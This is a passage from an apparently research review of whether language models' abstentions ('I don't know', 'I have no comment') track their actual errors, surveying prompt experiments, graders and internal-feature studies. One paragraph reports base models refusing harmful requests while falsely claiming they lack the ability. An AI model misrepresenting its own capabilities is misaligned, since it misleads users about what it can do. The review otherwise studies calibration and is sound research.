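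Moon varied the wording of the instruction and the threshold it stated independently. Moon tested twelve checkpoints from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3), using each family's model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimisation, and in its released form. The 1,000 short questions came equally from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Moon used greedy decoding and tested the combinations of wording and threshold on 500 of the questions.

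The basic prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below $t$. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention $t$. This scoring has the same break-even point as the penalty version of Kalai and colleagues' rule. The second format added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

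| Model | Basic prompt, no rule | Basic, $t$ = 0.5 | Basic, $t$ = 0.75 | Basic, $t$ = 0.9 | Added line, no rule | Added line, $t$ = 0.5 | Added line, $t$ = 0.75 | Added line, $t$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, released | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tülu 3, released | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| OLMo 2, released | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
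| SmolLM3, released | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Mean of all 12 | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. A model that followed the rule would have abstained at least as often at the higher threshold.

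Abstention was already at 93%, so the flat result might be a ceiling effect. Moon therefore looked at four other post-trained models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points. Model size may still matter, since Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters, and when Kumaran and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it did decline to answer more often as the threshold rose.

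The line both names the abstention and limits the reply to a few words. Other wordings suggest that naming the abstention matters more. At the same threshold, asking only for a short reply gave 9% abstention, below the basic prompt's 20%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know the answer, with no threshold, gave 55%. Two paraphrases of the threshold rule, at the same threshold, gave 35% and 10%.

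Individual decisions also broke the rule. If a model's belief about a question stays the same, it should never decline at a low threshold and answer at a higher one. With the basic prompt, the models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and the released OLMo 3 did it on 40%. Some of these reversals may be noise. When Moon sampled five replies to each of 100 questions at temperature 1, OLMo 3 made the same decision all five times on only 45 of them.

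To test whether the models understood the rule but lacked a good estimate of their own accuracy, Moon gave them one. On 50 questions, the prompt showed each model its own earlier answer, stated a probability between 20% and 95% that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly at it, the twelve models averaged 0.037. The score rose to 0.182 when Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers. This fits a further finding that Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own P(True) about as much weight as the probability in the prompt.

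Two of the additional models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to supplied probabilities, with scores of 0.46 and 0.31. But raising the threshold on real questions with the added line changed their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Evidently, a model that can apply a threshold to a number it is given doesn't necessarily apply one to its own answers.

### The models' choices compared with P(True)

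A high abstention rate could still be useful if the models answered the questions they were likely to get right. With the added line and a threshold of 0.75, they answered an average of 45 of the 500 questions. When forced to answer, they got 85% of those 45 right, compared with 47% of all 500. These averages imply that roughly 57% of their forced answers to the declined questions were wrong. The abstentions therefore tracked errors, but each model also withheld nearly 200 correct answers on average.

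Moon compared the models' choices with P(True) at equal coverage. If a model declined 100 questions, Moon also discarded the 100 forced answers with the lowest P(True), then counted how many correct answers each method lost. With the basic prompt, the models' choices lost 6.8 more correct answers per 100 declined questions than P(True) did (95% interval 1.2 to 12.2). On average, the models seemed to leave some of their own information unused when deciding whether to answer.

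This result was fragile. Across individual checkpoints, it ranged from 29 fewer correct answers lost per 100 to 19 more. It also depended on how Moon handled answers that changed between prompts. Using only questions where the answer stayed the same without the rule reduced the average difference to 1.3 per 100, while scoring each reply by its own answer instead of the forced one raised it to 14.8. In a similar comparison with P(IK), the models lost 5.9 fewer correct answers per 100 than P(IK) in the main analysis, but more in both checks.

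With the added line, Moon found no clear difference. Forced answers were 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate on the questions with the highest P(True) than on the questions the models chose to answer, but every interval included zero.

P(True) had a clearer advantage in controlling how many questions a model answered. Moon used the test questions' own labels to rescale P(True) so that it matched accuracy, then gave the forced answer only when the rescaled value exceeded $t$.

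| Threshold | Answered, added line | Accuracy, added line | Answered, P(True) rule | Accuracy, P(True) rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the P(True) rule scored clearly higher because it answered far more questions with accuracy well above 50%. The advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. It also depended on suitable labels. When Moon rescaled P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at 0.75, it answered 29% of questions and scored worse than abstaining on every question.

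Moon did not test whether any base model abstains. The study used OLMo 3 Base only to supply answers for comparison. The probabilities of those answers ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.89 on small sets of 100 and 200 questions, so the model would be a good candidate for a test of abstention.

### Phrase lists, first sentences and model graders

The simplest way to find admissions is to search for phrases. Chen and colleagues' list for Classical Chinese included direct statements such as "do not know", formulas of humility, rhetorical questions and words for "perhaps". A match shows only that the phrase is present, so a formula that officials used out of courtesy would count as an admission even when a detailed answer follows.

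Moon's version of this method searched only the first sentence for any of ten expressions, such as "I don't know", "not sure", "abstain" and "unknown". This avoids counting a doubt that comes up late in a long answer, but misses an answer that discusses the subject for two sentences before saying "I don't know". It can also count a correct answer as an abstention, for example when the answer is Joy Division's album "Unknown Pleasures".

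Instead of matching exact phrases, Yin and colleagues collected reference sentences that express uncertainty, and counted a reply as uncertain if any short chunk of it had a similarity above 0.75 to one of them. This allows for new wordings, although the references came only from GPT-3 and InstructGPT models. A larger problem is that their scoring treated uncertainty as correct only on unanswerable questions, even though the models often got the answerable ones wrong. GPT-4, which is post-trained, answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly, but saying "I don't know" to any of the others would have lowered its score.

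A second language model can judge the whole reply, but what it counts as abstention depends on its instructions. The grader in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a reply as abstention if it says "I don't know", states an assumption or objects to the question. Moon's main grader, Qwen3-30B, sorted replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and Moon counted the last group as abstentions.

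To check the methods, Moon labelled 300 replies by hand and settled disagreements with a second rater, an instance of Claude. On the 240 chosen at random, the Qwen grader matched the final labels 97.1% of the time and the automatic rules, which checked the first sentence for abstention and matched answers to a list, 83.8%. Without the added line, the choice made a large difference to the abstention rate at a threshold of 0.75:

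| Released model | Abstentions according to the grader | Abstentions according to the first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 70% | 62.3% |
| Tülu 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| OLMo 2 | 5% | 0.3% |
| SmolLM3 | 10% | 0.1% |

Across the twelve checkpoints, 12.7% of replies were abstentions declared in the first sentence, and another 7.7% were abstentions not declared there. In every family except OLMo 3, nearly all the abstentions were undeclared. Fewer replies used an abstention phrase in the first sentence but still attempted an answer, in the grader's judgement, though 11.8% of OLMo 3's replies did so after preference optimisation.

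Moon's conclusion about the models' choice of questions to decline depended on how abstentions were coded. Under the first-sentence rule, only four checkpoints had enough abstentions to compare with P(IK). According to the model grader, those four lost about as many correct answers as P(IK) would have, a difference of 0.2 per 100 questions declined, which suggests that they chose as well as P(IK). According to the automatic rules, they lost 17.2 more per 100, which suggests that they chose much worse. The automatic rules also graded correctness differently, so abstention coding may not explain the whole change.

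Both methods miscount admissions of ignorance. The grader counts any reply that never commits to an answer, including some that the token limit cut off, while the first-sentence rule misses admissions that come later. A researcher could avoid much of this by recording separately whether each reply explicitly says the answer is not known and whether it gives a definite answer anyway. The added line nearly eliminated the problem, with the two methods disagreeing on only 0.4% of replies. But it also changed the models' behaviour more than any other wording, so the prompt whose replies can be coded most reliably is a poor guide to what a model does unprompted.

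The danger is greatest with models that haven't learned to give short replies. Moon also ran a SmolLM3 checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning. It reached the 256-token limit on 99% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, and the grader coded most of its replies as abstentions. The checkpoint showed no sign of following the rule, yet it scored higher than a policy of always abstaining, which none of the twelve main checkpoints did. A base model could get the same undeserved credit unless the researcher cuts off its continuation after the first reply and counts rambling separately from abstention.

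### Reading the decision from the first token

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, avoid coding full replies by comparing the possible first tokens. They divide the vocabulary into a set $\mathcal{A}$ of tokens that usually begin an abstention and a set $\mathcal{C}$ that contains everything else. The commit-abstain margin for a question $x$ is

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

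The logit $z_t(x)$ is the raw score that the network converts into a probability for token $t$. A negative margin means that greedy decoding would start with an abstention token. The exponential of the margin, $e^{\Delta}$, is the ratio of the top answering token's probability to the top abstention token's. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its top answering token was about 26 times as probable as its top abstention token.

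To build $\mathcal{A}$, the researchers collected the first tokens of ten models' abstentions on a separate set of unanswerable questions and had people check them. The final set has 17 tokens, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "Unknown". The sign of the margin matched whether the full reply abstained in 97.6% of cases on average, and in at least 95.8% for every combination of model and dataset. Most exceptions were replies that began like an answer but then abstained.

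The margin could be very useful for a base model that almost never abstains, because it ranks questions by how close the model comes to abstaining. But all ten models were instruction-tuned, so the 97.6% may not hold for a base model. After post-training, a reply to a factual question that begins with "I" is usually "I don't know" or "I cannot determine". In a base model, "I" could equally begin an answer or a first-person story. A researcher would need to build a new token list from the base model's continuations, or use the probability of a whole phrase such as "I don't know".

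Nguyen and colleagues also tested how well the margin separates answerable questions from ones that have no known answer or lack the necessary evidence. The average AUROC was 0.811. They did not examine wrong answers to answerable questions, so this result does not show whether the margin tracks errors.

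## What has been found in base models

Researchers have published very little about what base models do when they can say "I don't know". Some of the most relevant experiments used models that had already been post-trained, so we need to check which models an experiment used before considering its results.

### Which models count as base models

In 2022 and 2023, papers often used the name "GPT-3" both for OpenAI's original base models, such as davinci, and for later versions trained to follow instructions, such as text-davinci-001. *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) calls its model GPT-3, but the model was text-davinci-002. Yin and colleagues treat the text-davinci models as instruction-tuned versions of davinci, so Cohen and colleagues' results are about a post-trained model.

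A different problem with newer base models is that their pretraining data may include text written by or for chatbots. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to base versions of Qwen 1.5, Gemma 2 and LLaMA 1. The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. This shows that a model can behave like an assistant before any post-training, although refusing a harmful request is not the same as admitting ignorance.

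LLaMA 1 7B refused about half of the harmful requests, which chatbot transcripts can't easily explain because its web data predates ChatGPT. When the researchers pushed its internal activity further towards refusal, it often claimed that it didn't understand the request or wasn't capable of it. A follow-up in the comments on the post tested Pythia 12B, a base model with public training data. Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests after a plain "User" and "Assistant" prompt, and all of them when the prompt also described a helpful AI assistant. Many of these refusals also claimed incompetence. So a base model may say that it can't do something because of the character it is playing, regardless of what it knows.

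### "Don't know" examples built from a model's own failures

Cohen and colleagues wanted to extract as many facts as possible from a model without its mistakes. They gave the model an entity, such as Alan Turing, had it list relations for that entity, such as "educated at", and then asked it for the answer to each one.

To find facts the model didn't know, they first gave it a prompt with eight answered examples and looked for wrong answers. They then wrote a prompt with ten examples. Five kept their correct answers, and the other five had "Don't know" as the answer to facts the model had got wrong, such as the birthplace of Ferydoon Zandi. The table shows the effect on 20 starting entities, where precision is the share of the model's stated facts that were correct.

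| Decoding | Examples in the prompt | Precision | Correct facts per entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | All answered | 77.5% | 12.5 |
| Greedy | Half "Don't know" | 82.9% | 10.2 |
| Sampling | All answered | 64.9% | 22.2 |
| Sampling | Half "Don't know" | 71.4% | 17.7 |

By a rough estimate, 40% of the facts the model withheld under greedy decoding would have been wrong, compared with 17% of the facts it still stated. The estimate relies on totals because the researchers never made the model answer the questions it had declined. Without "Don't know" examples, the model stated about 16.1 facts per entity (12.5 correct facts at 77.5% precision), of which 3.6 were wrong. With the examples, it stated about 12.3, of which 2.1 were wrong. It therefore withheld about 3.8 facts, of which about 1.5 would have been wrong. For sampling, the same calculation gives 52% of withheld facts and 29% of stated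 facts.

These estimates suggest that the model was more likely to admit ignorance when it would have been wrong, though under greedy decoding most of the facts it withheld would have been right. The estimates assume that the new prompt changed only which facts the model withheld. Precision also varied by 16 points or more between entities, so 20 entities are too few to establish a difference of five or six points.

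Cohen and colleagues report a much larger gain on 100 other entities, from 54.6% precision to 83.3%. But in their full method they also asked each question in several wordings and kept only answers that came up at least twice, so "Don't know" answers account for only part of the gain.

The examples may also have taught the model to decline questions about obscure names, which is simpler than recognising its own errors. Two of the answered examples were about Nicolas Cage and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, while the declined ones were about much less famous people and places. The pattern isn't perfect, because the prompt also includes an answered question about the employer of Wolfgang Sauseng, who is not well known. Cohen and colleagues could have tested this explanation by attaching the same number of "Don't know" replies to other questions, but did not.

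*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (Li, Rawat and colleagues, 2022) used a similar method on models with no post-training. It tested the ordinary base model PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and T5 at 3 and 13 billion. T5 learned to fill in gaps in text rather than predict the next token, so it is a base model only in the looser sense that it had no post-training.

They mainly wanted to train models to ignore irrelevant passages, which required knowing what each model would answer from memory. They wrote a separate prompt for each model. If the model had answered an example question correctly under several few-shot prompts, they kept the answer. If it had failed under most of them, they replaced the answer with "I don't know" for T5 and "?" for PaLM. The PaLM prompts also began with an instruction to answer only questions the model knew the answer to. Three of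 the nine examples in the smaller T5 model's prompt had "I don't know" as the answer, and two of the seven in the smallest PaLM model's prompt had "?".

All five prompts for ordinary questions include the same example of a declined question, an algebra question about how to add inverses to a structure called a monoid. Every model had failed this question, so the example shows a model that some questions are hard but gives it no information about what it in particular doesn't know.

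Li and colleagues sorted the models' replies into correct answers, abstentions and other replies. They published how heavily they used each group in later training, but not how many replies each group contained. They also didn't test the prompts without the examples of declined questions, or make the models answer the questions they declined. The study shows how to build a suitable prompt for a base model, but not whether the prompt works. The paper includes the prompts in full, so the study would be fairly easy to repeat.

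### Questions that nobody can answer

Yin and colleagues published results for base models, including the original GPT-3 models and LLaMA. Their SelfAware benchmark has 1,032 unanswerable questions, such as whether we are alone in the universe, and 2,337 answerable ones. They measured how well a model's expressions of uncertainty distinguished the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones.

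Larger models did better. Adding six worked examples to the bare question raised the score of davinci, the largest base GPT-3 model, by about 28 points. Instruction-tuned models generally did better than base models. Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on LLaMA, scored higher than the 65-billion-parameter base LLaMA.

The three examples answered with "unknown" asked about alien civilisations, nuclear war in 2050, and how many buses a class needs when the number of teachers isn't given. The other three examples included questions about Norway's national cheese and the tallest building in New York. The prompt therefore showed the model which kinds of question have no answer, and that may be the only reason davinci improved.

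The score was F1, which combines the share of uncertain replies that fell on unanswerable questions with the share of unanswerable questions that got an uncertain reply:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts uncertain replies to unanswerable questions, $FP$ counts uncertain replies to answerable ones, and $FN$ counts unanswerable questions that the model answered. A model that replied "unknown" to every question would score 2,064/4,401, or 47%.

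This score can't show whether a model recognises its own errors. Text-davinci-001, a post-trained model, got only 10.61% of the answerable questions right, so it got about 2,089 of them wrong. If it had recognised all of those errors and answered "unknown" to exactly those questions and every unanswerable one, its F1 would have been 2,064/4,153, or just under 50%. That is only three points higher than if it had answered "unknown" every time.

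Yin and colleagues reported accuracy on answerable questions for the InstructGPT series and GPT-4, but not for the base models. Their results show that base models can express uncertainty about open questions in philosophy or science, as people do in the models' training text. The results don't show whether base models also do so for factual questions they would get wrong.

### "I have no comment"

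In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested base models on questions that do have answers. They wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people get wrong because of a false belief. Human raters marked each reply as true or false and as informative or not. "I have no comment" counted as true but uninformative.

The researchers gave the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) several prompts. The default prompt had six solved examples, one of which answered "What is the square root of banana?" with "I have no comment". The "helpful" prompt added an introduction about a Professor Smith, who was told to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

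| Prompt | Informative replies | True and informative | Share of informative replies that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, solved examples | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| None, question only | 94.0% | 23.4% | 25% |
| Blog post | 86.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Chat between two people | 75.0% | 23.3% | 31% |
| Helpful | 63.3% | 21.4% | 34% |

With the helpful prompt, the model gave about a third fewer informative replies than with no prompt, and a larger share of them were true. The share of questions with a true and informative reply fell by only two points, whereas declining at random would have lowered it by about eight. If the model would otherwise have given the same answers with and without the prompt, about 93% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 66% of those it still gave.

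This is the best published sign that a base model's words can track its errors, but the assumption behind it is doubtful. The same calculation fails if we start from the default prompt, because the helpful prompt produced more correct answers than the default one. The helpful prompt must therefore have changed some of the model's answers as well as which questions it declined, as we would expect from a prompt that warns against myths.

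The comparison is harder still because Lin and colleagues tested many of their questions on this same model with the default prompt and dropped those it consistently got right, which partly explains its low accuracy under that prompt. Under every prompt, most of the model's informative replies were false, so even declining at random would mostly have removed errors. An uninformative reply could also be an irrelevant or circular statement rather than a refusal to answer.

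The model may also have declined questions because they sounded strange, like the one about the banana. Two of its replies under the default prompt are hard to explain as self-knowledge. It said you will have bad luck if you cross paths with a black cat, but when asked about a white cat, it said it had no comment. People have written a great deal about black cats and very little about white ones, so we would expect these replies from a model that imitates human writing. One pair of replies is weak evidence, though.

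Lin and colleagues gave the helpful prompt to only the largest model. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI study, later tried both prompts on base GPT-3 models of several sizes and found that the share of answers that were both true and informative didn't rise with size under either prompt.

### Signals that base models don't put into words

A base model might have useful information about its errors and still rarely say "I don't know". The P(IK) experiments described earlier showed that a base model can learn to predict its own success, but only with extra training. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for such information in the internal activity of base models without further training.

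Researchers asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

They then used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break a model's internal activity down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they measured how often it was active on unknown entities and subtracted how often it was active on known ones:

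$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

A feature active on 90% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones, for example, would score 0.85. Some features scored highly for all four entity types. One was active on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan", and another did the reverse. The "unknown" features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

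Because the labels came from the model's own answers, this is direct evidence that a base model contains a readable signal related to its errors. The signal may reflect how obscure an entity is in general rather than what this particular model knows, since an entity unknown to one model is usually obscure for others too. Leaving out partly known entities, for which deciding whether to decline is hardest, also made the two groups easier to separate.

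A model may contain a signal without using it. To test for this, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether a passage contained the answer to a question. They then removed the direction that the classifiers relied on and checked whether the model's replies changed. If removing it makes no difference, the model probably wasn't using the signal.

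The three models tested (Flan-T5, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML) were all instruction-tuned, and checking a passage for an answer is different from judging one's own memory. But there was a large gap between what the models could detect and what they said. On one set of questions, mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised Flan-UL2's F1 for recognising such questions from 46.3% to 92.3%. Even without that hint, the model's lower-ranked candidate replies often included one that said the question was unanswerable. Researchers could look for the same gap in a base model by calculating the probability it assigns to "I don't know".

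Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features they had found in base Gemma 2 affect the chat version. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the 2-billion-parameter chat model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and also refused one about a well-known basketball player. They strengthened random features as a comparison. When they removed the "unknown" feature's direction from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. The 9-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

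These results suggest that post-training connected a signal already in the base model to a new reply, declining to answer. Google had fine-tuned the chat model on examples that encourage it to decline rather than make something up. The researchers needed a strong intervention, though, adding a vector about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point. Gemma 2 is also one of the base models whose pretraining data may have included chatbot text, so the connection to refusing may have started to form before fine-tuning.

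Without post-training, the signal seems to serve a different function, affecting how the model recalls facts. To answer a question about an entity, the network has to move information from the entity's name to the point where the answer begins. The attention heads that do this focused more on the names of known entities than on those of unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced that focus even when the entity was known. The feature could have this effect without making "I don't know" any more likely.

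Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity and compared the scores for "Yes" and "No". The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities, and changing the features shifted the scores only slightly. In describing this test, they don't specify whether they used the base or the chat version. In a separate experiment on a chat model, they found a feature that separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

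### The missing table for a base model

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to compare the questions a base model declines to answer with the answers it gives when forced. The closest studies all leave out part of this comparison, though a complete one may exist in an appendix.

*FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge, gave post-trained GPT models the same 1,800 multiple-choice questions with and without an "I don't know" option. GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% right when it had to choose an answer. With the option, it declined to answer 96.4% of the questions and got 98.4% of the rest right. A researcher could easily run the same two conditions on a base model and compare the results question by question.

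An assistant's errors don't reliably show which questions its base model would get wrong. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version on factual questions. The base model scored 0.116 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 and did better on every type of fact, even though the tuned model had a detailed prompt with examples. The base model would therefore correctly answer some questions that the assistant gets wrong, and it would not need to say "I don't know" to those.

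Recent studies that include base models mostly test them on faulty questions. *AbstentionBench* compares Llama 3.1 8B Base with its post-trained versions on whether they abstain when they should. The base-model prompt in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* is also limited mostly to faulty questions.

The table ranks the partial evidence by how closely it bears on whether a base model's admissions track its errors.

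| Study | Model that declined | Did it decline in words? | Comparison with its own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Base GPT-3 | Yes, "I have no comment" | Rough estimate from totals |
| Cohen and colleagues | Post-trained GPT-3 | Yes, "Don't know" | Rough estimate from totals |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Chat versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 | Yes, but only the chat versions | Base model's errors used to find the features |
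| Yin and colleagues | Base GPT-3 and LLaMA, among others | Yes, in various phrases | None |
| Li and colleagues | PaLM and T5 without post-training | Yes, "I don't know" or "?" | Used to write the prompts, but no results |

Lin and colleagues' study ranks first because it is the only one here in which a base model declined answerable questions and the published figures give some idea of what it would otherwise have said. Cohen and colleagues' estimate is a little less affected by the prompt, which didn't warn against myths, but it comes from the wrong kind of model. Ferrando and colleagues show that a base model has something its admissions of ignorance could depend on, but leave open whether they do. The study of small Classical Chinese and GPT-2 models described earlier ranks with Yin and colleagues' because it counted a base model's expressions of uncertainty without scoring its answers.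 Li and colleagues had the most suitable models and prompts, and rank last only because they didn't report how often the models declined or what they would have answered.

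## How ordinary post-training changes which questions are declined

Post-training can make a model decline more often without making it better at choosing what to decline. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for answering questions with the help of retrieved documents, includes an example, Trust-Align 3B, although this model was trained specifically to abstain. It declined 395 answerable questions. The model it was trained from got 43.2% of those right, compared with 49.1% of all the answerable questions, so the declined questions were only slightly harder than average for that model. Yet Trust-Align 3B got only 22.7% of all the answerable questions right, down from 49.1%.

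Post-training also changes which questions a model gets wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The post-trained version scored 7.6 to 10.7 percentage points lower in every pair. Some of that drop may come from abstentions, because the study marked any reply without an accepted answer as wrong. The change in errors is another reason to judge each version's abstentions against the answers that same version gives when forced to answer, but studies of ordinary post-training have mostly measured only how often each version abstains.

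### Unanswerable questions at each stage

The most detailed comparison is in *AbstentionBench*, which tested Llama 3.1 base models and the Tülu 3 models built from them on 20 datasets. These mix answerable questions with ones that have no definite answer as asked. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and the researchers calculated

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

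Here $TP$ counts abstentions on questions where the model should abstain, $FN$ counts definite answers to those questions, and $FP$ counts abstentions on answerable questions. The table shows average accuracy on answerable questions and average recall.

| Version | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Recall, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
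| Tülu 3 after preference optimisation | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 70% | 66% | 74% | 64% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the 8B model much more accurate but left its average recall almost unchanged. Preference optimisation then raised recall by 10 points at both model sizes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lowered recall by one or two points, which the researchers describe as a degradation. A change that small could be noise, since they sampled the replies with a single random seed.

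The Tülu models abstained less often than the base model on questions with an underspecified context, such as a maths problem missing one of its numbers. The averages don't show this drop, most of which came during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that Tülu's training data contain too few such examples. The training recipe matters, because Meta's post-trained 8B model started from the same base and reached a recall of 66%.

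Parts of the method probably make the post-trained models look better than they are. Tülu's training data include the training split of CoCoNot, one of the 20 datasets, so those models had been trained on similar questions. The judge's prompt also included the label for whether abstention was appropriate, with a warning that it might be unreliable, but seeing the label could still have swayed close decisions. The base models, however, may have received credit for rambling continuations that never reached an answer, as an early SmolLM3 checkpoint did in Moon's study.

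Precision was close to 1 on most datasets, so the models rarely declined answerable questions. After post-training, the Tülu models' precision fell on questions about recent events. But precision, like Yin and colleagues' F1 score, is lower when a model declines an answerable question, even one it would have got wrong. It therefore can't show whether models decline the questions they would get wrong.

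*AbstentionBench* therefore mostly shows whether post-training helps a model notice that a question is faulty, not whether the model declines sound questions whose answers it doesn't know.

### Reasoning models

The largest losses in *AbstentionBench* came from training models to reason at length before answering. Recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to 46% for a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, and from 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct to 43% for a reasoning version called s1.1. The paper gives the average drop as "24%", meaning 24 percentage points, which is about a third of the models' original recall. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 66%, about the same as the non-reasoning models, so reasoning doesn't necessarily lower recall.

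The models often mentioned the fault in the question while reasoning. In one example, the researchers removed the details from a problem about a ladder sliding down a wall. The s1.1 model said several times that it didn't know the ladder's length, tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, and finally chose one of the listed speeds. Letting it reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but the share of unanswerable ones it declined stayed the same or fell.

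Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found a similar gap in five reasoning models. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a maths problem was unsolvable, but they did so on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable ones. In many of the failures, the model kept reasoning without settling on an answer until it ran out of tokens. When the researchers interrupted such reasoning and asked for an answer, the model correctly abstained in more than half of the cases. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could also distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, usually with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning. The models therefore had information that they didn't act on, but it was about whether a problem could be solved at all, rather than whether they were able to solve it.

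### An "Unknown" option on true-or-false questions

The high precision in *AbstentionBench* suggests that post-trained models rarely decline questions they should answer, but a small change in format can reverse this. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, revised in October 2026, Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three post-trained models 1,000 logic problems. Each problem gave a conclusion and facts that settled whether it was true or false. Half came from FLD, a set of computer-generated proofs, and half from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. The models answered each problem once with only "True" and "False" as options and once with a third option, "Unknown" or "Uncertain".

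The last column below is an estimate from the published figures. For example, DeepSeek's accuracy on FLD fell by 25.4 points when it declined 42.4% of the questions. If its other answers stayed the same, it had previously been right on 25.4/42.4, or 60%, of the questions it declined.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy with two options | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Declined | Estimated two-option accuracy on declined questions |
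|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 56% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 55% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 57% |

In every row, the model's estimated accuracy on the questions it declined is lower than its accuracy on all questions, so the models were more likely to decline questions they would get wrong. They also chose "Unknown" more often on FLD problems that needed longer proofs.

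Ling and colleagues also took the questions on which a model had chosen "Unknown" and asked them again without that option. The models got 66.1% of these right overall, and between 52.5% and 83.4% depending on the model and dataset. Their accuracy on all questions had been 79.4%. Part of that gap arises because the models declined most on FLD, the harder dataset. If each model had declined the same number of questions at random within each dataset, its answers to those questions would have been right about 75% of the time on average. The actual figure is about nine points lower, so even within a dataset, the models tended to decline questions they were somewhat more likely to get wrong.

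The rerun probably overstates how many of the declined questions the models could already answer. The follow-up prompt included the model's earlier reply, an instruction to pay more attention, and a statement that the question could be reasoned out. Each model therefore had a second attempt and a strong hint, whereas the 79.4% came from a single attempt with no hint. The estimates of 55% to 60% avoid this difference, but they assume that the models' other answers didn't change.

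Lucky guesses also matter with only two options. Ling and colleagues suppose that a model either knows the answer or guesses with a 50% chance of being right. If it knows a share $\alpha$ of the answers, its forced accuracy is

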